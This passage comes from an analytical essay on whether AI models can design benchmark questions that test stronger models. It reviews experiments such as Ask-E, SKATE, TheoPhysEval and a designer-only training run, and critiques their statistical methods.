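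This is good evidence that designers don't have to be more capable than the models they test, though it rests on two stronger models, only one of which was far ahead of Gemini. In the full game with six designers, Sonnet 4 had a rating of 30.7, Sonnet 3.5 had 25.7, and Gemini had 24.7. The ranking of the six models seems right, since it had a rank correlation of 0.92 with their MMLU-Pro scores.

In the full game, Haiku 3.5 answered none of its own valid questions correctly more than 55% of the time, yet its questions had correct answer keys and were fairly hard for the other models. A model can therefore write sound questions that it can't reliably answer, at least when a computer supplies the key. Gould and colleagues don't report whether Haiku's questions alone would have separated the Sonnet models.

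The designers made only limited use of trial and error. Both Sonnet models wrote harder questions as the game went on, but in a test with four models, giving designers more information about earlier rounds barely affected the ranking. Gould and colleagues found that most models did best on their own questions when the analysis included only questions that the designer had passed. They see this as evidence that models can design questions that favor themselves, but selecting questions because a model passed them will raise that model's score even if it lacks this ability.

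### Where the shortcuts run out

These examples show that a designer doesn't always have to be able to solve its own questions or be more capable than the models that answer them. Those abilities are more likely to be necessary when the designer has no shortcut. If a legal question depends on how to weigh conflicting precedents, for example, no program can supply the answer, so the designer has to reason it out. A designer also can't use trial and error on models that don't exist yet.

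Ask-E is poorly suited to demonstrating the claim because another model supplies the answer key and the probing questions reveal what the answerers can do. The instructions tell designers to work through a full solution, so capable models may succeed by solving their own questions. That would explain why stronger models did better, but it wouldn't show that solving the questions was necessary.

The answerer must also be unable to use shortcuts. Gould and colleagues point out that a model that can run code solves SKATE's questions trivially. Such a model could factor 2,021,027 just as easily. A designer that relied on such questions would also test a narrow set of skills.

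Some shortcuts still work against answerers with every tool. Gould and colleagues suggest asking for proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, so the designer needs no answer key. According to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers the next day. The Clay Mathematics Institute expects the proof to be arduous to understand (*Millennium Prize Problems Update*, 2026), so people can evidently verify an answer long before they understand it. But a proof checker doesn't measure how hard a theorem is to prove.

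People have a further advantage when they write questions about work they have already done. For *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), physicists supplied 50 unpublished research problems, often by changing the parameters of a calculation from one of their own papers. One contributor needed about a day to adapt such a calculation. Chandra and colleagues estimate that other experts would have needed several days without modern AI.

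They doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems. Yet the set clearly separated GPT-6-Astra, which solved 98%, from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which solved 54%. The contributors didn't have to be better than the best agent at physics problems overall. But Chandra and colleagues had asked for the hardest problems that met their criteria, and a score of 98% leaves almost no room to measure a better agent. Pratt and colleagues' worry is therefore justified in practice, because less capable designers may find it increasingly hard to challenge the best models.

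### Training a model only to write questions

When Pratt and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B only as a designer, its own mathematics scores rose slightly. The answerers were the 12 models no better than it at mathematics, so it couldn't learn from a stronger one. For each question, the designer earned 1 point if exactly one of two answerers passed, 0.2 if both did, and −0.2 if neither did. It also received a small penalty for formatting errors and a bonus for varied questions.

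They ran the training three times, for 200 steps each, with different random seeds. The table shows the original model's results and the average results of the three trained versions. Each model attempted every problem eight times.

| Benchmark | Problems | Average accuracy | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2022–2024 | 90 | 68.06% → 67.36% | 87.78% → 90.00% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 54.17% → 57.22% | 83.33% → 83.33% |
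| HMMT February 2025 | 30 | 45.00% → 45.97% | 70.00% → 72.22% |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 400 | 43.91% → 44.90% | 70.25% → 71.25% |

Each gain amounts to less than one problem on the two sets of 30 problems, and to about four problems out of 400 on IMO-AnswerBench. Average accuracy fell on the older AIME problems.

Pratt and colleagues report that average accuracy rose by 1.1 points overall, and by 0.7 to 1.4 points across the three runs, and conclude that the improvement is real. Those figures match a simple average of the four benchmarks, which gives a set of 30 problems as much weight as the set of 400. If every problem counts equally, the overall gain was 0.8 points, and the gains in the three runs were 1.1, 1.2 and 0.1.

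The runs also share a single baseline. If the original model scored slightly low by chance when Pratt and colleagues tested it, all three trained versions will seem to have improved. On IMO-AnswerBench, random variation in the original model's answers could give the baseline a standard error as high as 0.9 points, nearly as large as the gain.

The reward also depended partly on the trained model's own answers, because the model supplied the answer key by solving each final question once. It earned the full point only when its answer matched exactly one of the two answerers' answers, and lost 0.2 when it matched neither. Agreement with another model is a sign that an answer is correct, so the reward may have given the model some indirect feedback on its mathematics.

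The experiment is therefore weak evidence that designing and answering share some skills. It can't show that designing requires more ability than answering, because the designer was at least as capable as its answerers from the start. More direct tests would be to train a weak designer against stronger answerers, or to train a model only to answer questions and then measure whether its success in Ask-E improves.
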